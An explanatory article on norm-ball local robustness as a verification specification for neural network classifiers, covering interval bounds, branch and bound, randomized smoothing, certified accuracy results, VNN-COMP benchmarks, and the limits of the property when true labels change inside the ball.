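# Norm-ball robustness as a specification for neural networks, and what it leaves out

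## What does a norm-ball robustness property say, and how is it proved?

A neural network classifier has norm-ball robustness at a given input if it assigns the same class to every input within a small distance, epsilon (ε), of that one. These inputs form the norm ball, or epsilon-ball. The property is usually called local robustness because it concerns the surroundings of one input, not the whole input space. Researchers use it as a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must do. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the network meets the specification or to find a counterexample, meaning an input that the specification allows and on which the network gives a forbidden output.

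A classifier here is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. A grey-scale image is a list of pixel intensities, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a colour image is a list three times as long. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights, and verification then treats them as fixed.

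Interest in the property grew out of the discovery in 2013 that a very small change to an image, often too small to see, can change the class a network gives it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with noticing this first. Szegedy and colleagues used optimization to find these altered images, which became known as adversarial examples. Starting from an image x, they looked for the nearest image x′, in straight-line distance, to which the network would give a wrong class chosen in advance. Because that problem is hard to solve directly, they minimized a weighted sum of the squared distance and a penalty for not yet reaching the wrong class, and repeated the search with different weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that the group's search worked reliably, that on some datasets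 people could not tell the altered images from the originals, and that networks with other architectures or other training data often misclassified the same altered image.

Only a proof covers every point of the ball, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A standard gradient-based attack on an image of a handwritten eight, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no change of size 0.1 that altered the network's answer. Exhaustive search then found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

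### The definition

"Small distance" needs a formula, and the usual ones are the Lp norms. For a change v with entries v₁ to vₙ, the p-norm is (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Carlini and Wagner describe the three versions in wide use:

- L0 counts the entries that differ (strictly a count and not a norm). On images it is the number of altered pixels, by any amount.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. It can stay small when many pixels each change a little.
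- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any one entry. Every pixel may move, but none by more than the limit.

An ε means little unless the norm is also given. Moving from the point (0.8, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.3) is a change of 2 in L0, about 0.14 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. In two dimensions an L∞ ball is a square and an L2 ball is a disc, and the difference between them grows with the number of dimensions. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, and changing each by 8/255, a common L∞ limit, changes the image by about 1.74 in L2.

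Write fᵢ(x) for the score that the network gives class i on input x. The network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

fᵢ(x′) − fⱼ(x′) > 0 for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and every class j other than i.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) states the condition for the L∞ norm and takes i to be the class the network assigns to x. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) takes i to be the desired label. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies x correctly. Neither depends on whether a competent person would give the same answer throughout the ball.

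Local robustness is one instance of a more general form, which Liu and colleagues use to organize the field: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For local robustness, X is the norm ball and Y is the set of score lists in which entry i is the largest. Other choices of X and Y give other specifications. For a network that controls a machine, Y might contain only the commands that respect a hard safety limit. X need not be a ball, though a ball has practical advantages. An L∞ ball is a box, so it can be described exactly by a few linear inequalities, which many verifiers handle best. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test problem in this annual competition for verifiers as a network, an input condition and an output condition of this kind, and a time limit.

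*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack, such as Szegedy's search, as looking for an x′ that meets three constraints: it is an admissible input, it is close enough to x, and the network misbehaves on it. A proof of local robustness establishes that no such x′ exists.

### A proof by interval bounds

The ball contains too many points to test one at a time (infinitely many if the inputs are real-valued), so a verifier reasons about all of them together. The simplest way to do this is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the computation with a range certain to contain it and pushes the ranges through the layers.

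Take a network with two inputs and two scores,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and the reference point (0.8, 0.2). There h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 0, so the network answers class 1 with a margin, h₁ − h₂, of 0.6. Local robustness in L∞ requires the margin to stay above zero over the whole square around the point.

For a linear step, Gowal and colleagues represent each range by its midpoint and half-width. The midpoint goes through the layer like an ordinary input. The half-widths go through with every weight replaced by its absolute value, because in the worst case the errors all add up. With ε = 0.1, x₁ − x₂ has midpoint 0.6 and half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.8. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the ends of the new range. The full calculation for two sizes of ball follows.

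| Quantity | Range at ε = 0.1 | Range at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| h₁ | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| h₂ | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| Lower bound on h₁ − h₂ | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 |
| True minimum of h₁ − h₂ | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At ε = 0.1 the margin cannot fall below 0.2, so the verifier can certify that no input within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.2) changes the class. At ε = 0.2 the bound is −0.2, which neither proves nor disproves the property, but the property still holds. Inside the larger square x₁ − x₂ is always positive, so h₁ equals x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ + x₂ is below 1, h₂ is zero and the margin is x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.2. Where x₁ + x₂ is 1 or more, the margin is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂, which is also at least 0.2 because x₂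 is at most 0.4.

The bound came out too low because interval arithmetic doesn't track that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₁. The subtraction combines the smallest h₁, which occurs at x₁ = 0.6, with the largest h₂, which occurs at x₁ = 1.0, although no single input has both values of x₁. For this network the interval bound is 0.6 − 4ε and the true minimum is 0.6 − 2ε, so intervals can certify any radius below 0.15, while the network is robust at any radius below 0.3. Beyond 0.3 there are real counterexamples. The point (0.8, 0.55), at distance 0.35, gives h₁ = 0.25 and h₂ = 0.35, so the answer changes to class 2.

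A verifier is sound, in the definition of Liu and colleagues, if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that is not there. Interval arithmetic is sound because its ranges always contain the true values, so any error is on the side of caution. It is incomplete, as the larger square shows, but it needs very little computation, which Gowal and colleagues put at about two ordinary runs of the network. They also found that the looseness of the bound depends partly on training. When they included the interval bound in the training objective and raised ε slowly from zero, training produced weights for which the bound was tight.

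More precise methods track how the quantities depend on the inputs. Instead of a bare range for h₂, a linear relaxation bounds it by a straight-line function of x₁ and x₂. At ε = 0.2, the tightest such upper bound is h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.2. Subtracting this bound from h₁ = x₁ − x₂ leaves a linear expression whose smallest value over the square is 0. This improves on −0.2 but falls just short of a proof, since the definition requires a margin above zero.

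### Branch and bound

Splitting the input region closes the gap. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes the general procedure. It starts with a list containing the whole input region. At each step, it takes a region off the list and computes bounds on the margin there. If the lower bound proves the property for that region, the region needs no more work. If the upper bound shows that every point in the region violates the property, the procedure stops and reports a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the region, adds the pieces to the list and repeats. If the list becomes empty, the property holds everywhere. The bounds tighten as the regions shrink, which turns an incomplete bounding method into a complete verifier.

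In the example with ε = 0.2, cutting the range of x₁ in half raises the interval bound from −0.2 to 0 on each half. Cutting the range into quarters raises the bound to 0.1 on each quarter. For x₁ between 0.6 and 0.7, for instance, the bound is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The bound is positive on all four quarters, so the point is certified robust at ε = 0.2.

A verifier can also split on the ReLUs instead of the inputs. In the usual scheme, described in *Fast and Complete* (2020), the verifier treats negative and non-negative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases, and the ReLU is linear in each. The earlier argument by hand was a split of this sort, with one case for x₁ + x₂ below 1 and another for x₁ + x₂ at least 1. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several seemingly different verifiers are special cases of branch and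 bound that differ in how they choose, bound and split regions. As *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) points out, any actual input gives an upper limit on the smallest margin, so the procedure can also use a quick heuristic attack to search for counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

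Complete verification can require a great deal of computation. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the problem is NP-complete and that a solver working through every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs faces up to 2ⁿ linear problems for n ReLUs, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Practical tools avoid solving most of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) leaves out the ReLU constraints at first and splits on one only when repeated repairs fail. In tests on networks with 300 ReLUs from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, after it split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, tighter bounds had often fixed all the others as active or inactive.

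Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of these networks, at five arbitrary points and five L∞ radii. At one point, they proved robustness at radii of 0.01 and 0.025 and found counterexamples at 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. At another, they proved robustness at all five radii, but the proof took 6 seconds at the smallest radius and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at the largest. They expected robustness to vary from point to point, and concluded that engineers would have to set an acceptable threshold for each point.

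Katz and colleagues also described a global version of the property, which compares two copies of the network on any two inputs within a set distance of each other and requires their scores to be close. This version doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and they could prove it only for small networks. A global rule about classes rather than scores needs another adjustment, because any boundary between two classes has nearby points on either side. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual remedy, which is to let the classifier abstain and to forbid it only from giving two close inputs different classes without abstaining on either.

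### Randomized smoothing

By 2019 no exact method had scaled past networks of roughly 100,000 activations, and even the bounding methods, which need less computation, could not handle large image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the same kind of guarantee for a new classifier built on top of the unchanged network.

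Call the original network f. The smoothed classifier g takes an input x, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry, and asks which class f gives most often over all possible draws of the noise. That class is g's answer. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p₁, and any other class with probability at most p₂. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer stays constant within an L2 ball around x of radius

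R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p₂ is simply 1 − p₁, the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9 the radius is about 0.64, and with p₁ = 0.99 it is about 1.16.

The guarantee holds because moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the two clouds overlap heavily when δ is small compared with σ. Among all classifiers that give the top class probability p₁ on the original cloud, the one whose top-class probability falls most after the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. In that worst case, the probability after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p₁). The argument assumes nothing about the inside of f, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen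 and colleagues also showed that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the probabilities of the top two classes alone.

Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a large network, so the method estimates them by sampling. In the published experiments, it drew 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit on p₁. If the limit exceeded one half, it returned the class and the radius; otherwise it abstained. The procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g was not robust. This risk comes from sampling error in the confidence limit. When the limit is correct, the guarantee covers every point inside the radius, so that ball contains no counterexamples. Certifying a larger radius takes more samples, and a radius of 4σ at this confidence takes about 100,000 even if every sample gives the same class.

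Papers use the word "exact" in different senses. Cullen and colleagues call interval methods "exact" because they involve no randomness, and smoothing "high-probability" because it does. Cohen and colleagues reserve "exact" for complete verifiers and call interval methods "conservative".

### Certificates and certified accuracy

Each of these methods works on one input at a time. A certificate for a photograph establishes that the predicted class stays constant within ε of that photograph, but not that the class is right or that predictions are constant around any other photograph. To describe a classifier as a whole, researchers run the method on a labelled test set and report certified accuracy at radius r, which is the fraction of examples that the classifier gets right and for which the certificate reaches at least r. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. If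 the verifier certifies 600 of the images at radius r, and the classifier labels 550 of those correctly, its certified accuracy at that radius is 55%.

Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on a sample of 500 ImageNet images, choosing the best noise level for each radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change from black to white, or 1,000 pixels to shift by 8 levels out of 255 each.

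| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Random guessing among the thousand classes would be right 0.1% of the time. More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers ordinary accuracy, which is why the last column falls.

Gowal and colleagues report the complement of certified accuracy, the verified error rate, which is the share of test examples that the network misclassifies or the verifier fails to certify. Their 2018 figures, all for L∞, were 2.23% on MNIST's handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, 8.05% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and 67.96% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at ε = 8/255. The last figure corresponds to a certified accuracy of about 32%. They gave a complete solver ten minutes per example, then tried a looser linear bound, and counted any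 example still unsettled as an error. A stronger verifier can therefore raise certified accuracy without any change to the network's weights.

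## Why do researchers verify this property, and what is it good for?

Local robustness became the usual target of neural network verification partly because researchers can produce many specifications for it from a trained classifier, a labelled test set and a value of ε. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so one choice of ε gives 10,000 specifications, and nobody has to study what the classifier will be used for. Specifications based on a network's task take more work to write, and people wrote only ten for ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

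The ball also suits verification tools, since interval bounds and linear relaxations start from a box. In VNN-LIB, the file format for specifications in VNN-COMP, a robustness specification for a CIFAR-10 image lists a lower and an upper limit for each of 3,072 inputs, followed by nine alternative output conditions, one for each wrong class. The file describes a counterexample, and the verifier proves robustness by showing that no input satisfies the description.

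A box around an image was among the easiest properties to write in the VNN-LIB format before version 2.0 came out in 2026. Other requirements were harder to express. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the first version could not express properties that apply a network more than once, such as a comparison of its outputs on two inputs. Some benchmark designers got round the format's limits by changing the network. The format had no sine or cosine, so the team behind ml4acopf, a benchmark on electrical power grids, built the equations for the grid's physical limits into the network. Version 2.0 allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification.

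A shared dataset, norm and ε also make results comparable. Two teams that run their verifiers on the same thousand balls can count how many each verifier settles. The organizers of VNN-COMP list standard benchmarks and better comparisons among methods as goals of the competition.

Researchers also use the ball to train networks. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of error, at each training example. Robust training tries to lower the largest loss anywhere in the ball around the example, but computing that maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point an attack finds, which may understate the maximum. Certified training uses a verifier's upper bound, which may overstate it. For the two-input network above, with ε = 0.1, the margin was 0.6 at the reference point and 0.4 at the worst point of the ball,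 while interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of 0.2. With the standard loss for two classes, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), these margins correspond to losses of 0.44, 0.51 and 0.60. Several recent methods minimize a weighted average of the attack's loss and the interval loss. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) consider only L∞ balls and call this restriction standard in certified training.

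### How common norm balls are in the verification competition

According to the VNN-COMP repository, most of the benchmarks in 2020, the competition's first year, were image classifiers, with ACAS Xu as the exception. By 2022, six of the twelve benchmarks tested the local robustness of image classifiers. The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks, of which Kaulen and colleagues describe 22. The 2026 competition had 30, of which Ladner and colleagues describe 23. They also give the number of instances, or single test problems, in each benchmark. The benchmarks divide as follows by the property the verifier has to prove.

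| Property | Benchmarks, 2025 | Benchmarks, 2026 | Instances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball on pixels | 7 | 8 | 975 |
| Small region in another space | 4 | 4 | 1,273 |
| Physical or domain requirement | 7 | 7 | 663 |
| Synthetic test of verifiers | 4 | 4 | 312 |
| No description | 3 | 7 | 395 |
| Total | 25 | 30 | 3,618 |

The seven pixel benchmarks of 2025 are CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, ViT, CORA, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs Recognition and Yolo. For Yolo, an object detector, the property requires at least one predicted box to keep finding the same object. The four benchmarks with small regions in a space other than pixel space are cGAN, which varies the inputs of an image generator; MetaRoom, on camera motion; safeNLP, on sentence classification; and a benchmark on distribution shift.

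The domain group consists of ACAS Xu, ml4acopf, the Collins benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts, NN4Sys on databases and video streaming, LinearizeNN on a taxiing controller, and cersyve and LSNC-ReLU on the safety and stability of control systems. The synthetic group consists of SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL Verify Bench and Relusplitter, which rewrites older problems into harder equivalents. Collins Aerospace (not the Collins benchmark above), CCTSDB and MalBeWare have no descriptions in either year. Four new benchmarks in 2026 also had no descriptions: one on adaptive cruise control, smart_turn_multimodal and two variants of ACAS Xu.

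Pixel norm balls are no longer the majority of benchmarks. They made up 7 of 25 in 2025, or at most 10 if all three undescribed benchmarks are counted with them. Their number has barely changed as the competition has grown. *VNN-COMP 2024 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists 20 benchmarks, including the same seven.

Benchmarks that use a small region around a reference point, in whatever space, remain common. Adding the four that use another space brings the 2025 total to 11 of the 22 benchmarks described. The two groups together make up 62% of the 2026 instances, mostly because safeNLP has 1,080. The boundaries between the groups are loose. For example, the power-grid benchmark varies the electrical load within a small region around a known case, but it tests whether the solution stays within the grid's limits.

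### Certified accuracy in 2026

One of the 2026 benchmarks includes a full set of accuracy figures. For it, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, which averages an attack's loss and an interval loss. He then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet contains 64×64-pixel images in 200 classes. All radii are measured in the L∞ norm.

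| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
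| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Progress at the larger CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255, has been slow. Gowal and colleagues certified about 32% in 2018, compared with 35.49% for these networks, which Ladner and colleagues present as the state of the art. The record at that radius is higher, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, as the undisputed leaders there.

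The unsettled images matter most for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. That network is robust on 60.28% of images if none of the unsettled ones are robust, and on 74.61% if all of them are. For the standard network, the range is 66.04% to 72.62%. Because the ranges overlap, we can't tell which network is more robust, only that the verifier certified more images for the standard network in the time allowed.

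The same two networks illustrate a trade-off, since the wide one has higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that this trade-off makes a single pair of accuracy figures misleading. They searched automatically for the settings that gave each training method its best combinations of the two accuracies, then compared the resulting curves. Many published results had come from poorly tuned settings, and recent advances looked much smaller than the original papers had suggested, especially at large radii. No method was best everywhere. MTL-IBP tended to give stronger certificates, while another method, SABR, did better where ordinary accuracy was high.

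Researchers still report gains from newer methods. Melis and colleagues train a "teacher" network against attacks, then train a second network so that its outputs on attacked images match the teacher's outputs on the original images and its interval bounds stay tight. They report state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks, up to 5.40 percentage points higher than that of a variant that copies the teacher's internal features instead.

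For full-size ImageNet images, the certified accuracy figures come from methods related to randomized smoothing and use L2. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy at radius 1.5, and 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75, ahead of every method in its comparison. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported 37% on ImageNet at radius 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. An L2 change of 1.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a standard ImageNet input, moves each by about one brightness level out of 255. Other methods may do better on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports beating earlier methods on CIFAR-10 but trailing, on ImageNet, those that use diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise). Its method runs 9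 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based ones.

### Measurement error and contracts between components

A norm ball accurately describes measurement error when the error has a known bound. Suppose a pressure sensor reads from 0 to 400 kilopascals, and its data sheet guarantees an error of at most 1 kilopascal. If the network receives the reading divided by 400, the true value lies within ε = 0.0025 of the input. With several sensors, the possible true values form a box, which becomes an L∞ ball if the engineer divides each input by its sensor's tolerance. Rounding in a digital image also has a known bound. Rounding a brightness to the nearest of 256 levels causes an error of at most half a level, so the unrounded image lies in an L∞ ball of radius 0.5/255.

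In operation, only the sensor's reading is available, but the true value lies within ε of it. The verifier should therefore certify the ball around each reading, not only the balls around test examples chosen in advance. Interval arithmetic is fast enough that a system could check each reading as it arrives. If the check succeeds, the sensor's error has not changed the predicted class.

This argument requires a hard limit on the error. Many data sheets give a standard deviation instead, and Gaussian noise has no maximum. An engineer might set ε at three standard deviations, which covers 99.73% of readings. But if the input consists of 400 independent readings, the chance that all of them stay within that limit is 0.9973⁴⁰⁰, or about 34%. At five standard deviations, that chance is about 99.98%. The right ε therefore depends on the sensor, the number of readings the network takes, and how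 often the application can tolerate a reading outside the ball.

The limit can also come from another component. Suppose a tracking program reports a position guaranteed to be within 2 metres of the true one, and a network uses that position to choose a command. If a verifier proves that the network chooses the same command for every position within 2 metres of the report, the tracker's error cannot change the command. The team responsible for the network can rely on this without knowing how the tracker works, but must repeat the proof with a larger radius if a new tracker has errors of up to 4 metres.

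Contracts of this kind can limit a network's output as well as its input. NN4Sys includes specifications for learned indexes, which are networks that predict where a record is stored in a database. For every key in a given interval, the predicted position must fall within a specified range. This limits the prediction error, so the database has to search only a short stretch around the prediction. The range depends on how much searching is acceptable.

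### Stability of an aircraft maintenance network

The aviation industry wants robustness as one requirement among several. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for learning assurance, meaning the evidence that a trained model is fit for its purpose. Collins also contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP. In its description of the benchmark, reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, the company cites the EASA report and calls assessing correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a model has no unintended functions. A sudden jump in the output after a tiny change in the input would be one such function.

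The networks in the benchmark estimate remaining useful life, which is how much longer a part such as a bearing or an engine will last. Maintenance crews can use the estimate to replace parts when they need replacing and not on a fixed schedule, and pilots could see it during flight. The input is a window of measurements from several sensors over successive time steps, 400 to 800 numbers in all. There are three convolutional networks of different sizes, and the specifications are of three kinds:

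- Robustness properties start from a measured example and let between 2 and 16 inputs vary by between 5% and 40%.
- Monotonicity properties start from an example, shift inputs in one direction by between 5% and 20%, and require the estimate to move the right way. More wear, for instance, should not lengthen the estimated life.
- If-then properties give ranges for the inputs and require the estimate to fall in an expected range.

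Because the output is a number and not a class, an engineer has to define "the same answer" by choosing an output tolerance τ, as well as choosing the input limit. The robustness property is then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ for every allowed x′. If crews plan maintenance by the week, a difference of an hour may not matter.

Each kind of property can catch faults that the others miss. A network that always answers "100 hours" is perfectly robust, and it also satisfies monotonicity if the rule allows the estimate to stay level, but it violates an if-then rule that severe vibration must give an estimate below 20 hours. A network whose estimate rises gently as a part wears out could pass the robustness test and fail monotonicity. The if-then rule alone would allow the estimate to jump from 1 hour to 19 when one reading changes slightly, but a robustness property with a small τ would rule that out.

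The robustness properties here are also narrower than a standard norm ball. At most 16 of at least 400 inputs vary, so the region is a box in a few dimensions, which could represent a problem with a few measurements while the rest stay accurate. The percentages come as a range that users of the benchmark's script can adjust, but the description does not connect them to a particular sensor, so a maintenance team would have to do that itself. If its sensors are accurate to 1%, robustness to 40% is far more than sensor error requires, though it might suit a sensor that has begun to fail.

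### A minimum test and a test bed

Robustness at a very small radius is also a reasonable minimum test for an image classifier, even if nobody has measured the noise of a particular camera. If changing each pixel of a clear photograph by one brightness level changes the network's answer, the network has a fault that would matter in most applications. The radius for this test is ε = 1/255, because one level is the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. The test is still hard to pass, and the wide TinyImageNet network in the table was certified for only about two-thirds of the images it classified correctly.

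Failing a robustness test is more informative than passing one. A counterexample is a concrete input that anyone can run through the network. Passing is weaker evidence, because a classifier that gives every image the same class passes at every input. However, a failure is less clearly a fault as ε grows, because the ball may include images that should be classified differently.

Researchers also use norm balls to develop algorithms that they then apply to other properties. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition again in 2026, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track. Those instances included collision-avoidance rules and controller stability as well as norm balls around images, so its success across them is good evidence that the methods carry over. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an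 AI coding tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without any splitting, settled 1,551, so nearly half the instances do little to distinguish advanced verifiers from simple ones.

Norm-ball problems are imperfect tests because their answers are generally unknown in advance. If one verifier reports a proof and the others run out of time, the organizers cannot easily tell whether the proof is right. The synthetic benchmarks help. SAT ReLU, for example, encodes 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, so the correct verdict is known for each.

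When the goal is to test verification algorithms, ε only has to make the problems suitably difficult. The ViT benchmark uses 1/255 and excludes images for which a strong attack found a counterexample or a simple bound gave a proof. The ml4acopf team adjusted the size of its perturbations until a standard attack no longer succeeded easily, and acknowledges that the perturbations do not exactly match physical laws. A proof on one of these instances is evidence about the verifier's power. A grid operator who wanted to rely on the network would have to choose a new ε based on records of how much the grid's load varies.

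## Should every input inside the ball get the same answer?

Local robustness requires a classifier to give the same answer throughout the ball, so it is a sensible requirement only if the true label is also constant there. The true label is the answer that a competent person would give or that the facts of the task determine. If the ball around an image of a 3 also contains an image that people read as a 5, a robust classifier must get at least one of the two images wrong.

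*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) separates two kinds of error. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer and O(x) the true label, given by an oracle O that is always right. Suppose the classifier gets x right, and x* is an altered version of x within ε of it.

- In a sensitivity error, the answer changes and the truth does not: f(x*) ≠ f(x), while O(x*) = O(x).
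- In an invariance error, the truth changes and the answer does not: O(x*) ≠ O(x), while f(x*) = f(x).

A verifier searches only for points in the ball where the network's answer changes. It therefore never reports an invariance error, where the correct answer changes but the network's does not, and it reports every change in the network's answer as a violation, even where the correct answer changed too.

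*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, illustrates both errors on a task where the correct answers are known. The classifier must tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It measures the length of the first 490 coordinates and ignores the last ten, yet scores nearly 100% on test points. Enlarging the ten ignored coordinates of a point on the inner sphere until its full length is 1.3 moves it to the outer sphere without changing the answer, which is an invariance error. On the outer sphere, shrinking the first 490 coordinates and enlarging the last ten can change the answer while the length stays at 1.3, which is a sensitivity error. Ignoring the last ten coordinates causes both errors, but a search for sensitivity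 errors finds this fault only on the outer sphere.

### Digits that change inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues measured invariance errors on MNIST, then the only image dataset on which researchers could train networks to be robust at large radii. For the L∞ norm, their program took training digits of other classes and rotated, shifted, sheared and resized them slightly. It picked the version closest to the original digit, then moved each pixel of the original towards that version by at most ε. It searched only plausible target classes, always pairing a 1 with a 7 or a 4, for example.

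MNIST strokes are nearly white on a black background. At ε = 0.3, a perturbation can dim an existing stroke from 1 to 0.7 and brighten a new one from 0 to 0.3. At 0.4, the two strokes reach 0.6 and 0.4. At 0.5, they would be equally bright, and a perturbation could turn every digit into the same uniform grey image.

For L0, the program tried to change as few pixels as possible. It found the pixels where the original and the closest digit of another class differed by more than half the brightness range, grouped them into clusters, and tried adding different combinations of clusters. An image-generating network then scored how much each result looked like a real digit of the new class. Successful alterations changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

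Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges gave the digit the same label and that label differed from the original.

| Digits | Share whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
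| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The automated rates are less exact than they look, because Jacobsen and colleagues give 55% and 21% in a table but 48 and 14 digits out of 100 in their text. All the rates are also lower limits on the share of balls that contain a digit of another class, since an attempt can fail even when such a digit exists. The difference between 37% and 88% at ε = 0.4 shows how much the automated search missed.

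Tramèr and colleagues next ran the altered digits through a network from Zhang and colleagues (2019) with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automated digits for that radius, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with the judges on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-made digits.

The certificates were valid, and the wrong answers follow from them. If the ball around a certified 3 contains an image that people read as a 5, proving that the network answers "3" throughout the ball also proves that it misreads that image. The figures fit this explanation. The judges settled on a new label for 37% of the automated digits and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a network that always repeats the original label can agree with them on at most 63% and 12%.

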